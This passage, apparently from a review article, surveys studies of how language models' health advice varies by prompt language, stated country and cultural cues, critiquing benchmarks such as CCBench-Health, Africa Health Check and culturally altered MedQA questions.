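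These percentages exaggerate how often the answers conflicted, because Schlicht and colleagues counted partial agreement and missing parts as inconsistent, along with outright contradictions. For example, two answers were inconsistent if the English one told users to ask their doctor and the Turkish one didn't. GPT-4o's judgments also agreed only moderately with those of human readers in German, though agreement was better in Turkish and Chinese. Still, the pattern is plausible, since a model has more freedom in choosing caveats than in stating whether a treatment works.

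Newer models show a similar difference in Turkish. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, wrote 60 messages from imaginary patients with worries about braces, including pain, appearance and cost. They sent each message to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in May 2026. Most obviously, 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish answers broke off before the end, while none of the English ones did.

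Three Turkish orthodontists scored the complete answers from 1 to 5. For Claude and GPT-4o, Turkish answers scored 0.69 points lower on empathy and 0.38 lower on patient-centredness, which covered respect for the patient's decisions and phrases that invite a shared decision. They scored only 0.10 lower on personalisation. Each prompt included the patient's age, sex and clinical situation, and the models seem to have used these details in both languages.

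GPT-4o's Turkish answers were also shorter, averaging 190 words compared with 288 in English. The orthodontists tended to score longer answers higher, but Ozcan and Allaf report that the gap between the languages remained after they allowed for length. Agreement among the three raters was fairly low. All three worked in Turkey, so they may have noticed an awkward or cold phrase more readily in Turkish than in English.

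In the hip study, the effect of language on practical detail depended on the model. The specialists used a seven-item checklist to score actionability (how clearly an answer tells patients what to do) and also recorded minor omissions about safety.

Actionability (%, range of the middle half of answers) and number of answers with a minor safety omission (out of 36):

| Model | Actionability, English | Actionability, Chinese | Omissions, English | Omissions, Chinese |
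|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 42.9–57.1 | 28.6–42.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6–42.9 | 14.3–42.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3–42.9 | 28.6–42.9 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.6–42.9 | 28.6–42.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.3–42.9 | 28.6–42.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 14.3–42.9 | 14.3–42.9 | 1 | 2 |

ChatGPT-5.6's answers typically met three or four of the seven actionability items in English and two or three in Chinese. Claude Fable 5's answers were also less actionable in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were more actionable. Cao and colleagues found no unsafe answers in either language. They counted an omission as minor if they thought it unlikely to delay care or lead patients to do something dangerous, and found 16 of these in Chinese and 8 in English. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference.

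Each model answered each question only once, so some of the differences for single models may be due to chance. But Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in another pair of languages. In that study, ChatGPT-3.5 was about as accurate in Spanish as in English on sudden hearing loss, but its English answers were more actionable.

### Which differences remain in current models?

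The hip study gives the best evidence on current models, because all six of its models came out in 2026. It suggests that answers in English and Chinese still differ in practical detail, though no longer in accuracy. It does not show that the accuracy gap has closed for Persian, Hindi or Swahili, which have much less text online for models to learn from. The poorer Turkish answers about braces also date from 2026, but they came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were no longer new by then.

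It is not known whether current models still recommend therapists less often in Chinese or still underestimate depression in it. The studies by Jia and colleagues and by Xu and Hu were published in 2026 but tested the older models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. The differences may have shrunk as models improved, but a model can get better at medicine and still differ between languages in when it suggests a therapist.

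None of these studies counted how often answers mention relatives, carers or family decisions, though some of their measures could include such mentions. Schlicht and colleagues would probably count advice that depends on who is at home as a caveat about the individual patient, and suggesting that a patient decide with their parents might affect an answer's score for patient-centredness. But a lower score could equally reflect a missing warning or a brusque tone, so it cannot show that family content changed.

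Researchers could make a first count from existing answers. The hip study's questions cover self-management and care around procedures, where help at home matters, and Cao and colleagues offer to share their data. Researchers could count the mentions of relatives in the 216 English and 216 Chinese answers and note what each one recommends. This would show whether six recent models' advice about family differs between the two languages.

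## Why would a model mention family in one language and not in another?

Nobody has traced why GPT-4 stressed family support in Spanish, but several causes are plausible. Spanish health texts may mention relatives more often than English ones do, and models learn from both. A model may also treat Spanish as a sign that the user comes from a family-centred culture. Companies then train models further on people's ratings of answers, mostly in English, which may train them to address the patient alone. The difference could also come from chance or a translator's choice of words rather than from culture. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they would lead to different results in experiments.

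### Families in health texts

If Spanish texts about recovery mention relatives more often, a model's Spanish answers should too. Some writers add family to Spanish material on purpose. *Translating/Creating a Culturally Responsive Spanish-Language Mobile App for Visit Preparation* (Ruvalcaba, Peck and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, adapted an app that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. In the English version, patients could choose to discuss "Stress at Home or Work", shown with a picture of a house. The Spanish version has "Mi Familia" (my family) instead, with a picture of a family. The team also replaced "caregiving issues" with the Spanish for "I don't know how to care for a loved one".

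UXPA Magazine's *Language Barriers in Healthcare Information*, drawing on research for the US National Cancer Institute, likewise recommends that Spanish health content be "geared toward the family". Baek and Yu, in *Online health promotion strategies and appeals in the USA and South Korea*, found more collectivist appeals on South Korean weight-loss websites than on American ones. Sheer and Chen (2008), in *Intrinsic Characteristics of Health-Related Fear Appeals from Chinese Print OTC Ads*, found family harmony among the values in Chinese medicine advertisements, but had no English advertisements for comparison. None of these sources counts how often health texts in each language mention relatives, and English texts on cataract surgery mention them too.

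There is better evidence that the texts a model learns from can change its answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were more positive about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. When the researchers further trained an open model on media coordinated by the Chinese state, its answers on Chinese politics became more positive. Health texts could influence advice about families in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

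Language also affects which cultural facts a model can retrieve. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models on general questions and questions about local culture, in English and in the languages of 13 places. After adjusting for the models' weaker command of some of those languages, it found that models nearly always had better access to local knowledge in the local language. But a model can know a custom without recommending it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments changed with the language of a dilemma, but native speakers' values did not predict the models' decisions well.

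If the difference comes from the training texts, a model's emphasis on family should vary with the subject, since Spanish texts may mention relatives often in advice on childbirth and rarely in advice on contact lenses. The emphasis should also remain in Spanish answers whichever country the user names.

### Chinese and English questionnaires

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) argue in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* that models have cultural tendencies because they learn from cultural texts. They gave GPT psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. GPT's answers in Chinese were more interdependent (they put more weight on ties to other people) and more holistic (they paid more attention to context). MIT Sloan (2025), Lu's business school, reports that the researchers collected 100 responses per language for each measure, and that ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed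 the same pattern. It also reports that the language of the prompt changed the advice an insurer would get about its advertising slogans.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that each task had only 4 to 12 items, too few for firm conclusions. They therefore tested eight models in four experiments of 30 to 60 items each. Prompt language had no overall effect in any experiment, although it changed GPT's answers in two and ERNIE's in one.

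This retest also has weaknesses. Sun and Wang did not have the original items, so they wrote new ones. They also asked the models to give reasons, which can change the ratings. In one experiment they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person, which could easily hide an effect of language. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original paper, declined their critique because its editors did not think it challenged the conclusions enough. Most likely, GPT does respond to language on some questions, but not all models share a general "Chinese outlook" when used in Chinese.

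### The comparison with bilingual people

Survey researchers have long known that the language of an interview can change people's answers. *Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) compares this "language-of-interview effect" to prompting a model. The usual explanation is that a language brings to mind its associated culture. Jia and colleagues apply this idea to their ratings of depression, reasoning that English evokes cultures where seeing a therapist is normal, while Chinese evokes worries about reputation.

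A bilingual woman may have grown up with one language at home and learned the other at work, so each can remind her of different people and duties. A model has learned patterns in text and has no such memories, so comparing it with bilingual people describes its behavior without explaining how that behavior arises. Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can ask the same model a question in both languages. People often choose the language of their interview, and those who choose Spanish may differ from those who choose English in age or in how long they have lived in the country.

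Gao and colleagues tested models in English and Chinese on 42 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and found that the effect of language depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced people's real answers better in English and DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese, while GPT-5 and Qwen 3 were more consistent across the two languages.

### Does the model respond to the language or the country?

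If a model uses language as a proxy for culture, naming the user's country in English should have much the same effect as switching languages, and switching languages should add little once the country is named. Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit put ten personal dilemmas to three models and varied language and country separately. Responses to the English dilemmas with no country named scored 4.23 on a scale where 5 is strongly individualist.

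Average individualism score (1 to 5), for three models together:

| Country and language | Own language, no country named | Own language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China (Mandarin) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia (Russian) | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
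| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |

Spanish on its own made the advice only slightly less individualist than the English baseline. Naming Mexico in the prompt had a much larger effect, and the score was then almost the same in Spanish (3.52) as in English (3.50). In Hindi, by contrast, the score was already low before the prompt named India.

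That contrast makes some sense if the models use language as a proxy for country, since Hindi suggests mainly India while Spanish is used in some twenty countries. But Japanese suggests a single country just as clearly, and writing in Japanese lowered the score much less than naming Japan in English did. The models seem to respond more reliably to a stated country than to one suggested by the language.

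The models that scored the answers had each user's country as input, so their associations with that country could have affected the scores. Nigeria provides a check because its dilemmas were in English, which made the version without a country identical to the baseline. The two scored almost the same (4.17 and 4.23). Each figure in the table averages only 30 answers, though, so small differences may be due to chance.

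Jeripity Venkata's main conclusion, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people in the users' countries, is less secure. It depends on converting answers from the World Values Survey to the same five-point scale. On attitudes to authority, the conversion puts China at exactly 1 and Mexico at exactly 5, which would mean that everybody in China gave the answer at one extreme and everybody in Mexico gave the answer at the other.

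The advice on the dilemma about questioning a doctor against the family's wishes was more individualist than this doubtful benchmark, as it was for seven of the other nine dilemmas. But the family and the doctor are on the same side in this dilemma, so the score doesn't distinguish respect for relatives from respect for doctors. Advice to get a second opinion might also count as individualist, although it would be sensible in any country. The scores by language pool all ten dilemmas, so they don't show whether language changed the advice on this one. Jeripity Venkata has released the answers, so others could check this.

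### Training on people's ratings

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, point out that many companies that train models are American, employ American raters to judge answers and work mostly in English. If raters prefer answers that focus on the patient's own wishes, a model could learn to leave relatives out.

Models do seem to have a default of this kind. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found that when the prompt named no culture, most of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave answers closest to those of the United States on a survey of cultural values. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, one judge rated the advice at about 4.6 out of 5 for personal autonomy but 2.77 for family orientation. However, the default may be a tendency toward middling answers rather than American values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment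 in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension.

GPT-4 mentioned family only in Spanish. A default of not mentioning family could explain this only if it were weaker in Spanish, perhaps because the model was trained on fewer rated answers in that language.

Rystrøm and colleagues tested a version of this idea in Danish and Dutch, each spoken mainly in one country. A model's Danish answers should resemble Danish opinion if its values came from the text it first learned from, and American opinion if they came from later training in English. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI and Google to imagine surveying people on topics such as work, family and religion, and compared the imagined answers with real surveys.

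Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. So neither prediction held in every language. Even the Dutch result may not come from the later training, because most of the text in the earlier stage is also English.

Models with greater skill in a language did not reliably match its speakers' opinions better. Among Google's Gemma models, greater skill went with a better match in all four languages tested, but among OpenAI's models it did so only in English. In Dutch, OpenAI's more skilled models matched local opinion less well. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-4 mentioned family in Spanish because it was good at Spanish. A model's consistency when asked the same question repeatedly predicted the match better than its language skill did, so some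 apparent cultural differences may be random variation.

### Chance and wording

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between real countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

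Khan and colleagues also had models compare job application letters, some rewritten to sound individualist and others collectivist. The models' preferences changed significantly depending on whether the prompt told them to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. In another test, GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of some nationalities above others when it had to choose, but picked "no preference" every time that option was available. Khan and colleagues still see some value in such evaluations, but think a few narrow tests can mislead. Most of their tests used ratings, and written advice may be more or less stable than ratings.

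A model may answer differently in two languages because translation changed the meaning of the prompt. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rated humans and AI systems on eight qualities in English and Chinese. For productivity and emotional perceptiveness, the ratings of humans and AI systems differed only in English. Translating the Chinese terms back into English showed that only these two had shifted in meaning. The Chinese word for "productive", for instance, stressed efficiency more than output.

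If an English question in the eye-care study said "postoperative management" and the Spanish one said *cuidados* (care), the Spanish wording alone might have led the model to mention carers.

### How could researchers separate the causes?

The simplest first step is to write several versions of the same question about recovery from cataract surgery, independently in Spanish and English, and run each one many times. If mentions of family vary as much between two English versions as between English and Spanish, there may be no language effect to explain. Researchers should also account for the length of the answers, because a longer answer has more room to mention relatives.

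If a difference remains, researchers could vary the language and the country independently, as Jeripity Venkata and Jia and colleagues did, but count the mentions of family. They could ask each question in both languages, placing the user in Mexico, in the United States or in no stated country. If Spanish acts as a proxy for culture, an English-speaking user in Mexico should also get the emphasis on family, and a Spanish-speaking user in the United States should get less of it. If the cause is Spanish health texts, answers in Spanish should emphasize family whichever country the user is in.

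However, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more stereotyped answers when an English prompt named a culture than when the prompt was in the local language and did not name it. If a model mentions family more often when a prompt names Mexico, the increase could therefore come from a stereotype that Spanish alone would not have triggered.

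Testing the role of training requires open models. Researchers could compare the same model before and after its training on people's ratings, in both languages. If relatives disappear from the English answers only after that stage, the ratings are the likely cause. To test the role of health texts, researchers could train two copies of a model on Spanish recovery advice, one with the mentions of relatives and one without. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* used a similar method with political news. If only the first copy then recommends family help more often, the texts can produce the effect by themselves.

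## Do models respond when users reveal their customs and values?

A user who mentions fasting for Ramadan, or says her father makes the family's decisions, reveals more about her customs than her language does. In tests so far, models have made little use of such cues in health advice. Even after 18 conversations that revealed a user's customs, GPT-5.2 adapted to them only 6.5% of the time. Yet cultural details that should have made no difference led the same model to answer some exam questions incorrectly.

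### How does CCBench-Health work?

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models fit their health advice to what users reveal in conversation. It uses 60 imaginary users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Users from the same culture follow different norms, so a model cannot do well by assuming that all Nepali users, for example, are alike.

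The norms come from health profiles by Mosaica, whose researchers combine published sources with interviews with community members and health professionals. The profiles also describe migrant communities in Australia, according to Mosaica's *Cultural directory* (2025), so the Afghan norms may fit a family in Sydney better than one in Kabul. Varadarajan and colleagues used a Gemini model to turn each profile into 13 to 20 norms and link each norm to one or more underlying values, then checked the results by hand.

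All six lists include a norm about family decisions. The Afghan persona may leave a decision to her husband or father, or want him at the consultation. The Chinese and Vietnamese personas may leave the final decision to a senior relative, while the Burmese persona may prefer to involve the family.

For each value, the researchers randomly assigned each persona +1 (she holds it) or −1 (she does not). A persona's score for a norm is the average of these numbers across the values linked to it. She follows the norm if her score is above 0, avoids it if the score is below 0, and is neutral if it is 0.

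The Afghan norm has two values, family duty and religious adherence. For a persona who believes in family duty but is not religious, the calculation is:

(+1 − 1) / 2 = 0

She is neutral on this norm, and the benchmark leaves it out when scoring the answers she gets. If she held both values, the average would be +1, and a good answer should allow for her husband or father to be involved in the decision. If she held neither, the average would be −1, and a good answer should leave the decision to her.

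This formula has some odd results. The Vietnamese norm depends on family duty alone, so a Vietnamese persona who believes in family duty always follows the norm, while an equally dutiful Afghan persona may be neutral because she is not religious. The formula also treats not holding a value as a wish to avoid the norms that go with it. A non-religious persona therefore avoids halal food rules, although many non-religious people don't mind either way.

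### From conversations to scores

GPT-5.2 wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an assistant. Fifteen started from the opening lines of real chatbot conversations, and three from a health or lifestyle problem, such as feeling tired all the time. Personas stated practices directly, including deferring to elders, but showed communication habits only through their style. One persona, for example, often says "yes" to mean he is listening, not that he agrees. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept hints such as *Namaste*.

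They then asked each model 52 real questions from health forums on behalf of each persona, for a total of 3,120 combinations. For every norm that the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for what a fitting answer should do. It also judged whether each answer followed the recommendation. Its judgments matched those of two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time.

Varadarajan and colleagues do not state the language of the conversations, but their sample opening lines and instructions are all in English. If the conversations are also in English, the benchmark measures how models respond to cultural cues in English and cannot show whether a Nepali speaker would get more fitting advice in Nepali.

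### How well did the models do?

The follow rate is how often answers meet the recommendations for norms the persona follows. The avoid rate is the same measure for norms the persona avoids. Varadarajan and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. With the conversation history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%, so its combined score was:

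2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115

An ordinary average would have been 0.291, which would hide how rarely the model adapted to the norms that personas followed.

GPT-5.2's published results, by what it received:

| Information given | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.036 |
| Question and conversation history | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
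| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| Question and a list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

Even when the prompt explicitly listed the norms the persona followed, GPT-5.2 met fewer than a quarter of the recommendations, so missed hints cannot fully explain the low follow rate. Given the same list, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, with a follow rate of 26.7% and a combined score of 0.318.

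Scores were lowest for Afghan personas, averaging 0.088. Māori personas had high avoid rates, perhaps because Māori words and customs are distinctive enough for models to recognise. Varadarajan and colleagues do not give separate scores for family norms, so it is unclear whether models handle these better or worse than norms about food or modesty.

### Why is the avoid rate so high?

GPT-5.2's avoid rate was 47.3% when it knew nothing about the persona. With the conversations, it rose only 4.4 points to 51.7%, so most of that rate cannot come from understanding the user.

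Suppose a woman asks about the contraceptive pill, and the answer lists the side effects and encourages her to choose what suits her. This answer fits a persona who wants to decide alone, but not one who wants her husband involved. A model that gave everyone this answer would seem to resist stereotypes when answering the first persona, even though it had simply ignored the customs of both.

For all five models, the avoid rate was lower when the prompt listed the norms the persona avoids than when it contained the conversations. A model that used the cues should do better with the list. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 46.0% with the conversations to 27.7% with the list. One possible reason is that naming a custom in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even for a user who wants to avoid it. The open model Qwen-3.5 fell furthest, to 0.9%, but it often failed to produce a final answer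 when the prompt contained extra context.

Varadarajan and colleagues also found that models adapted less to personas who followed more norms, and they suggest that models treat such people as outliers. But the gap between the two rates is enough to produce this pattern. If answers meet half of the recommendations for avoided norms and hardly any for followed ones, a persona who follows more norms will score lower.

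### How far can the scores be trusted?

The follow rate probably makes the models look worse than they are. The average Chinese persona follows about eight norms and avoids about eight, so each answer has to meet about 16 recommendations. The Chinese list includes avoiding appointments on dates with the number 4 and reluctance to donate organs, which a sensible answer about a rash would not mention. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but its standard for relevance must have been loose. They did not test human doctors, so nobody knows what follow rate a thoughtful doctor would reach.

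The benchmark also has no separate measure of whether advice is medically sound. One Chinese norm is that a person may stop taking a prescribed medicine once the symptoms go away. Advice that follows this norm could be dangerous for a patient with tuberculosis.

The paper's scores without context are too low for all five models, while the scores for the other conditions match the rates they are calculated from. GPT-5.2's score without context should be 0.065, the harmonic mean of 3.5% and 47.3%, but the paper gives 0.036. With the corrected figure, the conversation history raised GPT-5.2's score by about three quarters instead of tripling it.

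The paper's text lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models, but the results table has DeepSeek-R1 instead. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and recommendations and judged the answers, which may have given it an advantage when it was tested itself.

The comparison of GPT-5.2 with itself is more reliable than its absolute scores, because the same judge used the same recommendations each time. In that comparison, 18 conversations raised the follow rate by only three percentage points.

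### Do users want their customs reflected?

The little evidence available from real users suggests that both kinds of persona exist. *OpenBloom* (2026) cites a reproductive health chatbot in urban India that gave individualistic advice about contraception and ignored family-centred decision-making, although its designers had put a lot of work into the prompt.

Some participants in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a chatbot for menstrual health, valued the chatbot because they could ask it about things their families kept silent about. One participant found it hard to raise such questions at home and liked that the chatbot contradicted myths her relatives believed. Advice to talk to her mother first would have sent her back to the conversations she found difficult.

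### Do models default to Western medicine?

A patient's country may also matter, since treatments differ from place to place. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical models favour Western drugs for patients in Africa, where about 80% of people rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. The benchmark pairs countries with herbal remedies, in more than 130 combinations, and includes only remedies with published evidence that their effectiveness and safety are comparable to a standard drug's. *TreeProbe* (2026) is a similar benchmark for Tibetan medicine.

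The main evidence of a Western default comes from a fill-in-the-blank test of three small models. The researchers described a patient in an African setting and compared how likely each model was to complete the sentence with a herb or with a Western drug. Without examples or further instructions, the drug was the likelier completion in about 73% of cases for BioMistral-7B and about 80% for the other two. But a name like "chloroquine" is far more common in text than *Spilanthes oleracea*, a herb's botanical name, so the results may reflect how familiar the words are rather than a bias towards Western treatment.

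A multiple-choice test with two herbs and two drugs as options did not show the same default. When the prompt contained only the four names, four of the five models chose a herb about half the time, and OpenBioLLM-70B did so 79% of the time.

When the researchers added the patient's age, country and illness to the question, the models picked the right herb in 48% to 52% of cases, up from 25% to 39%. Nimo and colleagues credit the cultural context, but the new question also asked for a "traditional medicinal herbal plant", which ruled out the two drugs among the answer choices. A model that knew nothing about African medicine could then get 50% by guessing between the two herbs. Two of the models also have identical figures in this condition, which suggests a copying error.

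Nimo and colleagues then added misleading notes to the options, such as one saying that the correct herb was widely used in rural Southeast Asia. OpenBioLLM-70B's share of correct answers rose from 48.9% to 59.2%, which they interpreted as a sign that superficial cues sway the model. But they had also added an instruction to choose a traditional remedy. The model's share of Western drug choices fell from 13.9% to 2.2%, which is enough to explain the whole increase in correct answers.

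In one question, a man from Cameroon has malaria, and the expected answer is a herb instead of chloroquine. Malaria can kill within days, and resistance has made chloroquine unreliable in most of Africa, so neither is a safe choice. Nimo and colleagues concede that the herbs and drugs may not always be equally effective. When a model chooses the drug in a test like this, the choice may reflect a Western default or reasonable caution about an untested alternative.

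### Cues that should make no difference

A patient's customs can affect which advice is useful, but they should rarely change the diagnosis. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) added details about three groups to 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians.

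Some versions changed the patient's identity, for example to a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city. Others added a circumstance, such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque, and some did both. A clinician confirmed that the correct answer stayed the same. The full set had 1,650 questions, including the originals and a control version.

The control version added a sentence in which the patient arrived with a family member and showed ID. It was meant to be neutral, but it also gives a rough idea of how models respond when a question mentions a relative without any other cultural cue.

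Correct answers (%), averaged over the three groups where a version had cultural details:

| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Identity | Circumstance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 86.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.0 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

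Compared with the neutral sentence, a single cultural detail made little difference to most models' accuracy, but combining identity and circumstance lowered accuracy for every model and every group. GPT-5.2 answered 139 of the 150 original questions correctly and 136 with the neutral sentence, but only 128 to 131 with both cultural details. When the models had to briefly explain their answer before giving it, the combination lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by less, 2.7 points on average, but still lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 5.2 points.

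Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri read some of the models' mistakes. The models often assumed without evidence that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or attributed the symptoms to a diet or lifestyle that the question did not mention. This stereotyping drew the models away from the clinical details that pointed to the right answer.

The consistent direction of the drops is better evidence than the paper's statistics. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ throughout, even where GPT-5.2's score ranged only from 134 to 138 correct answers across groups. It also concludes that identity matters more than circumstance, but the two had almost the same effect for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Part of its argument uses a count of explanations that mention culture. For DeepSeek-R1, this count includes 210 wrong answers to the questions with both details, although the accuracy figures imply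 only 56.

### When patients use their own words

Exam questions describe patients in a doctor's language, but a patient may bring up relatives, duties and beliefs along with the symptoms. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways: in clinical language, in the voice of a patient worried about money and work, and in a voice full of family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% correct answers on the clinical version, 54.6% on the one about money and work, and 53.1% on the one about family and tradition.

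In one case, an eldest son brings his father, a shopkeeper, to the doctor because the father's behavior has changed. The shopkeeper says that he does not "see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. In the clinical version, which says that he denies hallucinations, eight of the 11 correctly chose Pick's disease, another form of dementia.

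Singh and colleagues think the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because eight models also chose Lewy body dementia in the version about money and work, where the shopkeeper says he isn't seeing things.

The retellings in a patient's voice were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added medically relevant details such as a home remedy. Neither difference explained the lower accuracy. However, the model that wrote the retellings used a more random setting for the patient's voice than for the clinical version, so Singh and colleagues do not claim that the voice alone caused the drop. All 12 models tested were fairly small, and larger ones may lose less accuracy.

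On CCBench, GPT-5.2 usually ignored customs that a persona wanted it to respect, but on some of the altered exam questions it gave weight to cultural details that had no bearing on the answer. Making a model more attentive to culture could therefore improve its advice while making its diagnoses less accurate.

No study appears to have measured, in the same conversations, both whether a user's background changes the diagnosis and whether it changes the advice. Researchers could ask a model about a woman's symptoms with and without mentioning that she leaves medical decisions to her father. The diagnosis should be the same each time, but the advice about bringing her father to the appointment could reasonably differ.

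## How have evaluators measured cultural appropriateness?

Evaluators have used patient-information scales, reviews by clinicians who speak the language, checklists based on imaginary patients, and rubrics written for each question. These methods can reveal faults in an answer, but none directly measures whether a model mentions family more often in one language than in another. An answer that is right for the patient's country can also score poorly on a rubric.

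Suppose a woman asks how to use her eye drops after a cataract operation. The Spanish answer tells her to have her daughter put them in, while the English answer tells her to wash her hands and do it herself. Some evaluation methods would miss this difference, and others would find it only if the evaluator had anticipated it.

### Patient-information scales

Researchers often assess written health information with standard scales. Cao and colleagues used several in their 2026 study of hip disease, including these four:

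| Scale | What it covers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Reliability of sources, treatment options, overall quality | 16 items, each from 1 to 5 |
| EQIP-20 (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) | Evidence, sources, actionability, presentation | Share of applicable items marked "yes", out of 20 |
| PEMAT-P (Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool), actionability part | How clearly the text tells patients what to do | Share of applicable items marked "agree", out of 7 |
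| QAMAI (Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence) | Accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources, usefulness | Total from 6 to 30 |

None of these headings is about family or culture. The closest item is probably DISCERN's question on support for shared decision-making, for which raters look for suggestions of things to discuss with family, friends or health professionals. An answer could score well on this item by suggesting questions for the doctor, without mentioning relatives. The item can change an answer's total by at most 4 points, on a scale from 16 to 80.

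The two answers about eye drops could easily get the same PEMAT-P score, since both clearly tell the patient what to do. A rater using QAMAI might consider the patient's home life when judging relevance or completeness, but the score would not show whether the rater had done so.

The two specialists in the hip study had good to excellent agreement on every measure. That shows they applied the scales in much the same way, but not that the scales cover everything a patient needs. Studies like this could easily include family by adding help at home, where it matters medically, to the points specialists look for when they check accuracy.

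Readability scores are even harder to compare between languages. Cao and colleagues needed different formulas for English and Chinese, so a score in one has no direct equivalent in the other. In both languages, all six models gave answers that were too hard to read by the study's standard for patient materials.

### Review by native speakers

A clinician who speaks the patient's language can notice problems that rating scales don't cover. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, Ismail, Ahmad Azman and colleagues (2026) used expert review while building a simulated patient in Malay and English for medical students in Malaysia to practise asking about symptoms and medical history. GPT-5 wrote short exchanges in which a doctor asks a question and a patient replies, and consultants from nine specialties reviewed 59,184 of them.

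The consultants gave each question and each reply a single score from 1 to 5. They considered clinical relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and how human the text sounded, but had no separate item for cultural fit. The questions averaged 4.52 and the replies 4.58.

The consultants' written comments are more informative than these scores. They found some of the Malay too formal or technical for a patient, who would usually call diabetes medicine *ubat kencing manis* and chills *seram sejuk*. They also noticed missing questions about the patient's job, travel and daily activities. Doctors ask about these as part of the social history, which also covers living arrangements, so similar reviewers could notice that a model had ignored who the patient lives with.

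The scores are weak evidence. One cardiologist was responsible for all 2,843 exchanges about the heart. The scores for these exchanges averaged 3.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so nearly all must have been 4. Where several consultants covered a specialty, they settled disagreements by discussion. Ismail and colleagues did not keep the original scores, so nobody can calculate how often the consultants disagreed. They also do not report whether the consultants were native Malay speakers, although many of the consultants' comments are in Malay.

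The study tested practice conversations for students, so it provides little evidence about advice to patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the finished model's replies, and clinicians did not review the model. The average score was 4.77, compared with 4.68 for the same model before its extra training.

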